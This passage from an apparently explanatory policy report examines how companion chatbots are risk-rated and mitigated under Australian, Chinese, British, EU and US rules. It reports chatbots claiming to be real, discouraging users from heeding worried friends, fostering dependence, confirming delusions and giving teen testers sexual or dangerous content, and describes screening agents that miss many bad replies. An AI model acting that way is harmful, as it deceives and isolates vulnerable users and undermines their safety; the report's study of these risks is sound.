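The larger weakness is that the codes don't define high, moderate and low risk. Suppose the invented service has 8,000 children among its weekly users in Australia. At ChatGPT's rate of 0.15%, 12 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If 5% of those 12 received a reply that encouraged self-harm, there would be about 31 such replies a year. One assessor could call the risk low because fewer than one in 10,000 of the children would receive such a reply in any week, while another could call it high because children would receive more than two of these replies a month.

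Some of the guidance supports the second assessor. Under the social media code, a service with many child users is considered riskier than one with few, which suggests rating the service as a whole. eSafety also tells companies to choose the higher tier when an assessment falls between two, but a company that believes its risk is clearly low will not apply that rule.

The tiers are also relative to other services in the same section of the online industry, so Tier 1 under the social media code doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of risk as Tier 1 under the code that covers stand-alone chatbots. That code also covers ordinary websites and file storage, and almost any companion chatbot would look risky compared with those.

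### What eSafety found at four companion services

In October 2025, before the codes applied to chatbots, eSafety required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September. It found that none of the four companion services had robust age checks. The services relied on app store age ratings or on users stating their own age.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
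|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No; it did not look for self-harm |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm, worldwide, in three months | 642 | 28 | 2 | None recorded; its terms did not mention self-harm |
| What changed afterwards | Added age checks and removed chat for under-18s | Ended free access to chat | Promised further age checks | Withdrew from Australia |

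Report counts are a poor guide to which service was safest. eSafety asked companies only for reports they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. Chub AI's terms did not specifically mention self-harm, so users had little basis for reporting it as a breach. Character.AI was also much more popular, at least in Australia, where 5% of the children surveyed had used it, compared with 1% for Chai and less than 1% for each of the other two. An assessor who used complaints to estimate likelihood would have rated the service that directed users to help as the most dangerous of the four.

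The findings also show that a company can state concern about harmful material without having strong safeguards against it. All four companies told eSafety that they considered self-harm material unlawful or harmful, but Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Neither had tested all of its models for ways to produce harmful material.

These findings about missing safeguards come from the companies' own answers. eSafety did not measure how often a child received a bad reply. Several of the services have since changed enough that the findings no longer apply to them.

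### Common Sense Media's product ratings

Common Sense Media rates AI products without needing their developers' cooperation. It judges each product against eight principles, including putting people first, helping people connect, being trustworthy and keeping children and teenagers safe, and then gives it an overall risk level. In 2025, the levels it gave chatbots were minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable.

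Its best-known rating came in April 2025, when it assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with researchers from Brainstorm, a mental health innovation lab at Stanford University. Testers posing as teenagers easily got around the age restrictions and obtained sexual content and dangerous advice. Companions claimed to be real and discouraged users from listening to friends who were worried about them. When one tester mentioned hearing voices and wanting to go into the woods, the companion answered as if she had proposed an adventure for the two of them.

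Common Sense Media concluded that such companions pose an unacceptable risk to everyone under 18. It based this partly on the bad replies and partly on the design, which encourages emotional attachment in users who are still learning how relationships work. Better filters would not fix the design problem, because a companion that never mentioned sex or self-harm could still lead a teenager to spend every evening with it.

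The assessment showed that these failures could happen and took little effort to produce. It couldn't show how often they happen to ordinary teenagers, because the testers chose what to say and had no access to the companies' traffic. "Unacceptable" is therefore closer to a decision than a measurement. It combines a judgement about the risk with a judgement about how much risk to children anyone should tolerate, so a parent who disagrees about what is tolerable can't work out from the label how large the risk was judged to be.

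### China's assessment duty

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services apply to products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The company must carry out its own safety assessment when it launches such a service, makes a major change to it, or the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed what the assessment would cover in a draft in December 2025. The company would report how many users it has, how old they are and how long they spend on the service. It would also explain how it recognises users in danger, what it does in an emergency and when a person takes over the conversation. The assessment would also cover complaints, the correction of earlier problems and compliance with the other rules, including a reminder after two hours of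 continuous use. The company would send the report to its provincial regulator.

Most of this information concerns the company's safeguards. It would show whether a human can take over from a companion character, but not necessarily how often the character gives a bad reply before that happens. The information on age and time spent is still valuable because it describes exposure, which a test of single replies doesn't measure.

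The user thresholds determine when a company must do the work, but they don't measure how dangerous the service is. A companion with 90,000 monthly users can harm each of them as badly as one with 110,000. The thresholds still direct attention to the services where a fault would reach the most people, and the launch requirement covers smaller services when they start.

### British and European rules

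Britain's Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, requires companies to assess the risk of several kinds of illegal content, including encouraging or assisting suicide. Under Ofcom's guidance, they rate each kind as negligible, low, medium or high, with a separate assessment of risks to children. The Act covers chatbots that search the web, and services where users can share chatbots or their output with each other. It was not written for private conversations between one person and a company's own chatbot. In February 2026 the government announced a plan to bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026).

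The EU's AI Act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, but it does not classify a chatbot as high-risk merely because it offers companionship. The Digital Services Act requires yearly assessments that cover users' mental wellbeing only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the invented service would be far too small to be covered.

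### One service under three schemes

Suppose the invented service operates in all three countries, asks users to state their age and uses a basic filter for explicit talk of suicide.

In Australia, the chatbot would probably be in Tier 1 for self-harm material because thousands of children use it, it doesn't reliably identify them, and its characters tend to agree with users. The company would have to introduce proper age checks. With a stronger filter and good test results, the company could argue for Tier 2.

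Common Sense Media would probably rate the companion characters unacceptable for under-18s, since they have the same features as the products it tested. The general chat's rating is harder to predict, because in 2025 the organization's ratings of general chatbots ranged from moderate risk for ChatGPT to high risk for Google's Gemini for teenagers and unacceptable for Meta AI.

In China, the service would have needed an assessment at launch and again as it grew, because its one million weekly users are already ten times the threshold for monthly users. Replacing the language model might count as a major change and require another assessment. The general chat might be exempt if it offered no emotional interaction. These rules would not assign the service a risk level comparable to "Tier 1" or "unacceptable".

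| | Australian codes | Common Sense Media | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company | Outside testers | The company, which reports to a regulator |
| What the scheme rates | Risk that children will generate listed material | Overall risk of the product to minors | Safeguards and compliance, without a level |
| Likely result | Tier 1 for self-harm material | Unacceptable for the companion characters | Assessment required |
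| Reinforcement of suicidal ideation | Covered for children, if a reply encourages self-harm | Covered for minors | Covered |
| Emotional over-attachment | Missed | Covered for minors | Covered |
| Delusional feedback | Missed | Tested, but not a separate rating | Not named as a separate harm |

The Australian rating misses the most because it concerns a category of content. Even for suicide, it may not cover every reply that matters. The companion character's reply to the sixteen-year-old who feels she is a burden never mentions suicide, so a company could argue that the reply neither encourages nor promotes it. Over-attachment and delusional feedback are even harder to fit into the categories, because a character that says "I missed you" every night or agrees that the neighbours are spying has not generated restricted material.

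The Australian tier and Common Sense Media's rating also do not cover adults, such as the widow who turns down her sister's invitations and the man who suspects his neighbours. China's scheme covers both. Its December 2025 draft told companies to assess how dependent users had become and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. It also banned companies from designing a service to replace social contact. Its more general rules against misleading and manipulating users could cover delusional feedback, but a company could follow the draft line by line and finish its assessment without testing how a character responds to a false belief.

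Australia has begun to close one of these gaps. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, which will require online services to produce written risk assessments every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The law covers AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Members of the lower house had voted to add chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage dependence in place of human relationships (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). That description is close to the definition of over-attachment, but it applies only to children.

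The new assessments could also cover delusional feedback if they are broad enough. The law firm Mallesons notes in *Digital duty of care* that a September draft required companies to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks". After so many published accounts of chatbots confirming delusions, a company would struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseeable. But a general duty lets the company choose which risks to list and how to rate them.

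### Whether companies should rate themselves

The best argument for self-assessment is that the company has the information. It knows how many children use the service, how long they stay and which model wrote each reply. It can measure the rate of bad replies in real conversations, while an outside tester sees only the conversations on its own accounts. The company can also repeat the assessment before every release, while an outside rating may describe a model the company has since replaced.

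Self-assessment also makes someone inside the company responsible for the rating. A manager who has to sign a written method and explain a "low" rating is more likely to notice that nobody has tested the characters on teenagers. Questions from a regulator may have a similar effect. After eSafety's notices, three of the four companion services changed their products or promised to, and the fourth left Australia, though the new codes and bad publicity may also have contributed.

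The main argument against self-assessment is that the company benefits from a low rating. In Australia, a company rated Tier 1 instead of Tier 3 has to pay for age checks and safety staff, and may lose a large share of its teenage users. A company can get the rating it prefers without lying, by choosing the more favorable of two reasonable definitions, as in the example of 31 replies a year, or by trusting a filter that it has tested only on explicit statements. Some companies may also lack staff who can do the assessment. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff, so it is unclear who there could have done it well.

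Australia's codes limit this freedom. The correct tier depends on objective criteria, whatever the company decides, and the regulator, eSafety, can demand the assessment and the reasons behind it. But eSafety generally does not intend to publish companies' compliance reports, so parents and researchers have little chance to challenge a rating. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant has argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work. In Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she calls for regulators to have the powers and technical skills to examine AI systems directly.

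Outside assessors lack traffic data, and they may have interests of their own. Common Sense Media campaigns for limits on companion chatbots for minors, so it has a stake in the result, although it doesn't earn more when a product fails.

The two approaches work better together. The company should produce the rating, because it has the data, and an outside assessor should check it against the same data. Suppose the invented service reports that its characters gave bad replies in 2% of risky exchanges with children. The assessor could draw its own random sample of 500 of these exchanges and have independent clinicians score them. At the company's rate, the clinicians should find about ten bad replies. If they found 40, the company would have to explain the difference before anyone relied on its tier. Because the sample would contain children's most private conversations, the company would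 first need to remove names and other identifying details, and the assessor would need to strictly limit who could read the conversations.

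## Matching mitigations to risks

After assigning a service a risk level, the company still has to choose mitigations to make it safer. An expensive or legally required mitigation may do little about the risk. A mitigation matches a risk if it interrupts a specific step in the chain of events leading to harm, reaches the people in danger and does less harm than it prevents. A helpline number in the terms of service could in principle prevent an injury, but hardly anyone in a crisis will see it there.

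### Calculating the net reduction

The effect of a mitigation on a risk is:

Net reduction = (share of risky exchanges reached × share of harm prevented among them) − harm added

Each side is a share of the harm that would occur without the mitigation. Suppose the invented service adds crisis referral, a message that directs a suicidal user to a helpline or other human help. If the service detects 90% of risky exchanges and referral prevents 20% of the harm in those, the risk falls by 18% (0.9 × 0.2), before counting any harm the mitigation adds. If 50 injuries a year would otherwise follow risky exchanges, referral prevents nine and leaves 41.

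Once detection is this good, improving it further achieves little. Detecting every case would raise the reduction in harm from 18% to 20%, whereas preventing 30% of the harm in detected cases, instead of 20%, would raise it to 27%. The company should therefore put most of its effort into what happens after detection.

The calculation assumes that the exchanges the detector misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. If the missed 10% account for 30% of the injuries, perhaps because those users only hint at their plans, referral applies only to the exchanges that lead to the other 70% and prevents 14% of all injuries.

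A mitigation can also harm people who were never at risk. At 99% specificity, the detector would raise about 519,000 false flags a year. If one in 100,000 of these flags led to an equally serious injury, for instance because a lonely user stopped confiding in anyone, referral would cause about five injuries while preventing nine. The net reduction in injuries would be about 8%.

### Which link each mitigation breaks

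| Mitigation | Link it acts on | Reinforcement of suicidal ideation | Emotional over-attachment | Delusional feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Bad reply | Good match | Good match if training covers guilt and claims of need | Good match if the model learns to question unsupported beliefs |
| Real-time screening of replies | Bad reply | Good match for explicit encouragement | Partial, since each reply may look harmless | Partial, since the screen can't check the user's story |
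| Crisis referral | Injury | Good match if the user accepts help | Poor match outside a crisis | Poor match if the user sees no need for help |
| Contacting a guardian | Injury | Possible match in an emergency, if the contact is safe | Possible match for a child | Risky if the contact is part of the delusion |
| Age limits | Vulnerable user | Minors only | Minors only | Minors only |
| Session limits | Risky exchange | Weak match, since one exchange can be enough | Plausible match | Plausible match, by interrupting repetition |
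| Identity disclosure | Injury, by changing how the user takes the reply | Weak match | Weak match, since people can love what they know is software | Partial match, for beliefs about the chatbot itself |

These matches are judgements about mechanisms, not measured effects. Retraining has the best support, from OpenAI's estimates of replies in real use.

Age limits do not protect adults such as the widow or the man who suspects his neighbours. They also work only if the company knows which users are children. Most American state laws on companion chatbots protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to know a user's age, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though in Georgia these efforts need only be proportionate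 to the risk of access to sexually explicit features. China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors.

### Legal duties on crisis referral

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. Companies usually can't offer a chatbot in the state without a protocol for doing this. Tobey and colleagues note that several laws also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders and violence towards others.

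Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's requirement is the most specific. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the chatbot must give a suicidal user a link and contact details for 988, the national crisis line. If the company identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the company must design using clinical best practices and expertise. The company must also prevent replies that encourage suicide or self-harm.

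Oregon's law may not protect every user who needs it, because it covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained relationship and that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls this definition narrower than those in California and Washington. In Oregon, the depressed sixteen-year-old would probably be covered when she talks to a companion character but might not be if she confided in the service's general chat.

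Companies in Oregon must also publish the number of referrals they make each year. A total of 60,000 could mean that a large number of users were in danger, that the detector was oversensitive, or that a few people triggered it repeatedly. It would not show how many of the users referred contacted anyone.

### Whether people follow referrals

Most of the evidence comes from apps and websites, not chatbots, and it is discouraging. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. When someone reported even slight intent to act on those thoughts, an automated tool offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using the services and responded to the reason given. It ran 221 times for 36 people, who usually engaged with it, but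 none reported contacting a service. The most common reasons were that it wouldn't help, that they wanted to manage alone and that it would take too much time or effort.

Many of those 36 people may not have been in acute danger, because the researchers set a low threshold. The group was also small. Even if 8% of such people would use a crisis service, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 36 would.

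A larger trial took place on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where about 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe thoughts and little wish to make contact to read either general advice or a message addressing their own reason for hesitating. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the group given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the group given general advice.

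The tailored message had no detectable effect on clicks, but both groups clicked far more often than ordinary visitors reach the contact page. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", so a simple, direct choice may matter more than persuasive text. But participants had volunteered for a study, which could explain some of the difference, and a click doesn't prove that anyone made contact.

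Coppersmith and colleagues cite an earlier trial with a better result, in which addressing people's reasons for hesitating was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. If one person in ten would have used a service anyway, that increase would raise it to about one in eight.

These results make the 20% in the worked example look optimistic. Suppose contacting a helpline prevents half the harm to the users who do it. Then 40% of detected users would have to contact one for referral to prevent 20% of the harm to detected users overall. If only 10% did, referral would prevent 5% of the harm to them, and the overall reduction would be 4.5% instead of 18%. A good reply might also help someone who never calls, but nobody has measured by how much.

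The helpline itself probably helps. Shastri (2026) reports in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* that nearly 4,400 fewer American teenagers and young adults died by suicide in the first two and a half years of 988 than researchers had projected, a rate about 11% lower. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* adds that the gap was larger in the ten states where calls rose most, and that England, which had no comparable line, saw no similar change. This is good evidence for a study without random assignment, but it describes a whole population rather than people referred by a chatbot.

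A referral can still fail after the user acts on it. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the 988 crisis line's answer rate had improved for calls but fluctuated for texts and chats. Some users also fear losing control. CBS News reports that counsellors can summon emergency services without the caller's consent if other attempts to calm the situation fail. A chatbot would therefore mislead a user if it promised that nothing would happen without her agreement.

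People who confide in chatbots may be especially reluctant to call a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. About 60% said they were always or often likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis, while helplines ranked fairly low. Most of the 202 adults surveyed for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for using AI was to avoid burdening others. Telling the sixteen-year-old to talk to her mother asks her to do what she is avoiding. A better reply would first address her belief that she is a burden.

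### What chatbots do after a refusal

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot referred the user to help, 99.7% of the time in its first reply, but their behaviour after that varied widely.

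| Behaviour | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusals before it stopped referring (maximum 10) | 9.94 | 8.17 | 0.01 |
| Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking | 0.7% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Conversations in which it referred the user again after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

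Gemini 3.7 Flash would rank first by number of referrals, but it mostly repeated the same advice and hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the user first refused it, but kept asking about safety. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Asking this is a standard part of training ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal, though the mixed results from the app and website trials suggest that it won't persuade everyone.

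All five chatbots tested in two versions persisted less in the newer version, and in OpenAI's two product lines persistence fell by about half. The simulated user was a fixed script without a personality, and the chatbots had no companion character or added safeguards, so results for a real product could differ.

Nepal and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. This makes Oregon's "additional intervention" hard to design, because the clinical best practices the law relies on were not developed for chatbots. The hypothetical service could reasonably have a character ask about immediate safety, ask what makes contacting someone difficult, and suggest a smaller step, such as texting instead of calling. Clinicians would need to test this sequence before the company could claim it prevents harm.

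### Contacting a guardian or emergency contact

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require companies to collect each user's age and details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If there are clear signs of a threat to life, such as self-harm, or of a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly notify the contact. Violations that endanger life or health and cause harm carry a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

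The December 2025 draft also required companies to hand such conversations to a human operator, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires "necessary measures" but doesn't mention a human operator. A company could perhaps comply by sending automated messages to the user and the contact, which would be cheaper, but nobody would check whether the alarm was false.

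The case for notifying someone is strongest when death may be minutes away. Referral often fails because the suicidal person doesn't call, and notification doesn't depend on that call. If the sixteen-year-old says she is about to act, a message could wake her mother in time.

But the mother might not be safe to tell, and an adult's emergency contact could be an abusive partner or one of the people he believes are spying on him. Users may also hide their thoughts if they know the company will tell someone. Coppersmith and colleagues raise the same concern about researchers who phone participants, though the evidence for it is mixed. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, users with more serious problems were less likely to want a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

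Concealment can cancel out the benefit of a stronger measure. Suppose referral prevents 20% of the harm among detected users and notifying a contact prevents 40%. If notification makes users so guarded that the service detects only 40% of risky exchanges instead of 90%, it reduces harm by 16% overall, less than the 18% from referral. Limiting alerts to clear and immediate danger, and telling users about that limit in advance, should reduce both concealment and false alarms. Under this limit, the service would not alert the family of a user who says only that she is tired of being alive.

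Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), considers the balance between protection and users' autonomy a key question that the Chinese rules leave to be settled in practice.

### Agents that screen replies

Referring users to outside help does little when a character gradually makes them dependent on it. Some researchers propose a screening agent, a second language model that reads the conversation and intervenes when a reply looks manipulative.

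Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) describe a mitigation called SHIELD in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*. It checks for five problems: over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive role-play, manipulation to prolong a conversation, and encouragement of isolation. When it detects one, it adds a warning to the chatbot's reply. The researchers sent 100 prompts to each of five models, which produced 498 usable conversations. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the replies (12.9%) inappropriate.

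SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies, a sensitivity of 59.4%, and wrongly flagged 22 (about 5%) of the acceptable ones. The researchers report that it cut the rate of inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%, but this counts every reply it caught as harmless. The user would still have seen those replies with a warning attached, so the test doesn't measure how much harm SHIELD prevents.

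SHIELD's flags would also be less accurate in ordinary use. If 1% of real replies were inappropriate, only about 10% of the flags would be correct, compared with 63% in the test. Each test conversation was a single exchange, so the test could not show whether SHIELD detects patterns that take weeks to develop. The results also depended heavily on the wording of SHIELD's instructions. With the shortest version, it caught only 30% of the inappropriate replies.

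*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests an agent that reads the whole conversation so far. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, traditionally to a celebrity or fictional character. Claude wrote 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a flattering chatbot without one, and ten showed neither. Another Claude model judged each conversation five times after every message.

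| Votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering conversations blocked | Neutral conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring a unanimous vote gave a perfect result, but the sample was tiny, and Claude models both wrote and judged the conversations. Even with no false alarms in 20 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot, which would be expensive for a million users.

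The study counts blocking a flattering conversation as an error, because flattery isn't a parasocial relationship. But if the chatbot was flattering a man about his imaginary discovery, stepping in would be right for a different reason. A company that uses one agent for several harms has to define what counts as a correct flag for each one, and decide what the agent does after flagging a conversation. The agent blocked one conversation because the user's opening message said the chatbot was the only source she trusted. Ending the conversation there would punish her for something the chatbot hadn't caused, whereas rewriting its reply could encourage her to check other sources.

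### When one mitigation worsens another harm

Suppose the service ends every conversation in which a user mentions suicide. This prevents 40 of the 50 injuries that would otherwise occur. But the characters' better replies had been keeping 45 other users from injury, and without those replies, these users are injured. Total injuries rise from 50 to 55. In the formula, the policy prevents 80% of the original harm and adds 90%, so the net reduction is −10%.

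Keeping the conversation going can also cause harm. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 between persistence in referring and this behaviour. When one simulated user rejected a referral, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort a frightened person for the night, but it could also strengthen her attachment to the chatbot and make her less likely to turn to anyone else.

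*CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, requires a chatbot to provide a hotline number in a crisis and to stay present. It also ranks over-promising that fosters dependence among the most serious failures. A chatbot can satisfy both rules by saying it will keep talking now while the user decides whom to contact, without claiming it will always be there.

Mitigating delusional feedback involves a similar choice. A character that bluntly contradicts the man who suspects his neighbours may stop reinforcing his belief but drive him to a chatbot that agrees with him. The company would then see fewer delusional conversations on its own service without knowing whether he was any better. The risk register should therefore list each mitigation under every harm it might reduce or increase, and the company should monitor all of those harms after introducing the mitigation.

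### Accepting residual risk

Even a well-matched set of mitigations leaves some risk, and the company can't find out how much by adding up the reductions. Suppose retraining halves the harm and referral prevents 18% of what remains. Together they reduce the harm by 59%, not 68%, because referral can't prevent an injury that retraining has already prevented:

1 − (0.50 × 0.82) = 0.59

About 20 of the original 50 injuries a year would remain. The true number could be higher if retraining mostly fixes replies to explicit statements, because the remaining cases would then involve indirect statements, which the detector also tends to miss.

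The people who decide whether to run the service with those 20 injuries are not the people it would injure. Ben-Zion and colleagues point out that many AI companion companies depend on keeping users engaged, which gives them a reason to resist safeguards. A manager whose bonus depends on how long users spend in the app shouldn't make this decision alone. A senior executive and a clinician who can refuse should both sign it, and the record should state the estimated number of injuries, the uncertainty, the mitigations they rejected and the date of the next review.

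Users can accept some of the risk themselves. The widow may reasonably decide that the character's companionship is worth the risk of becoming too attached, as long as the provider has told her about that risk and she can leave easily. The sixteen-year-old can't make that decision for herself in the same way, and a delusional man can't weigh the danger of a belief he thinks is true. His neighbours, who may also be at risk, haven't agreed to accept any of it.

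Users' general satisfaction does not replace their consent. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the benefits of AI support were widely shared, but people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more replies that facilitated harm and more reliance on AI. A vote among all users could therefore approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

The law also limits which risks a company may accept. A company covered by any of the twelve state laws must provide crisis referral, even if it considers the benefit small. In China, a company that discovers a major safety risk in its service must act, for example by restricting features or suspending the service. Oregon lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, if the company broke the state's companion law. If the user was harmed even though the company followed its protocol, that law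 provides no compensation, although other laws might.

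## Session limits, pauses and break reminders

Lawmakers have specified session limits more precisely than most other mitigations. China requires a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. From July 2027, California will limit children's companion chatbot sessions to one hour by default. Companies can easily measure how long someone uses a chatbot, but they often can't tell whether a character's replies are making that person worse.

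People use similar names for measures that work differently:

| Measure | What sets it off | What it does | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Time spent chatting | Suggests stopping | Carry on |
| Hard cap | Time spent chatting | Ends the session or the day's use | Wait until the limit resets |
| Crisis pause | What the user writes | Stops the chatbot's replies | Contact a helpline, or wait |
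| Context cap | Number of messages in a conversation | Ends the conversation and clears the model's record of it | Start a new conversation at once |

A crisis pause isn't strictly a session limit, because it can begin in the first minute. A hard cap protects the user's time, including time for sleep and other people, while a context cap is meant to maintain the quality of replies, which may get worse as the conversation grows.

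### Whether long use causes harm

The argument for session limits has three steps:

1. Users come to more harm the longer they use a chatbot.
2. The length of use causes at least part of that harm.
3. A limit makes people use the chatbot less.

The best evidence for the first step is about the number of messages in a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

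Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when its Bing chatbot produced disturbing replies late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to drift from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length, according to Morrin and colleagues. They also cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn.

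Better training can reduce this problem. In OpenAI's 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, but the October version stayed more stable. A context cap that made sense for the first version might therefore achieve little with the second. The company should repeat a long-conversation test with each new model before deciding whether to have a cap and where to set it.

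The evidence on hours of use is weaker. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who chatted for longer ended up lonelier, but distress may have led to the long sessions.

Long sessions can be associated with harm without causing it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are already distressed. Half of them have sessions of more than two hours, compared with a tenth of the other 900. Over a year, 20% of the distressed users and 2% of the others get worse, regardless of session length. About 8% of the users with long sessions would then get worse, compared with about 3% of the rest, because distressed users are more likely to have long sessions.

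| | Sessions over two hours | Shorter sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 50 | 50 |
| Other users | 90 | 810 |
| Expected number who get worse | 11.8 | 26.2 |
| Share who get worse | 8.4% | 3.0% |

In this example, users with long sessions are almost three times as likely to get worse, but session length has no effect, so capping it would prevent none of the harm.

The evidence is mixed. In the survey of adolescents mentioned earlier, distress predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later distress. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants suggests that use causes some loneliness, but it does not suggest that a third hour does more harm than the first.

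This objection applies less to tests of long conversations because the tester sets the length. These tests support the claim that long conversations can lead to bad replies, though later messages in a test may also be harder to answer well. They don't show that long use harms people in other ways, such as by cutting into their sleep.

The third step has the least support. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT reminds people to take a break during very long sessions, but gave no figure for how many people then take one. Users can dismiss a reminder in a second, and can get around a cap by opening another account or using another company's chatbot. Video game playtime limits have the same weakness, since players can switch games or borrow an adult's account.

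The invented service could test this step by randomly assigning adult users to a reminder after one hour, a reminder after two hours or no reminder, then comparing their total use over the following month. Total use matters more than the length of the interrupted session because people might leave sooner but come back more often. The company would also need to ask users about their sleep, time with other people and use of other chatbots, since its records don't include these.

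### The most a cap can prevent

Suppose 40% of the service's risky exchanges happen after the second hour of a session, and the company introduces a two-hour cap. Half of the users simply restart, on a second account or with another chatbot. If risky exchanges are spread evenly among users who reach the cap, the largest share it can prevent is:

0.40 × 0.50 = 20%

In the net-reduction formula, this is the benefit before subtracting any harm the cap adds. The true figure is likely to be lower, because some users who stop will have the same exchange the next morning, and those who restart are probably the most dependent. If the users who restart account for 80% of the risky exchanges after the second hour, the cap prevents 8% (0.40 × 0.20). A reminder that persuaded one user in ten to stop would prevent 4%, if those users were typical.

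Injuries could fall by more than risky exchanges do. If safeguards weaken over time, the 40% of risky exchanges that come late might lead to 60% of the injuries, and halving those exchanges would then prevent 30% of injuries. The company can use its own records to measure the share of risky exchanges that come late, and clinicians can compare samples of early and late replies, but neither method measures how many users moved to another service.

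A shorter cap, such as one hour, would stop more risky conversations, like those about persecution, but it would also interrupt more people writing a novel or preparing for an exam. The company could apply the cap only to companion characters, but a user who confides in the general chat would then have no limit.

### Time limits in law

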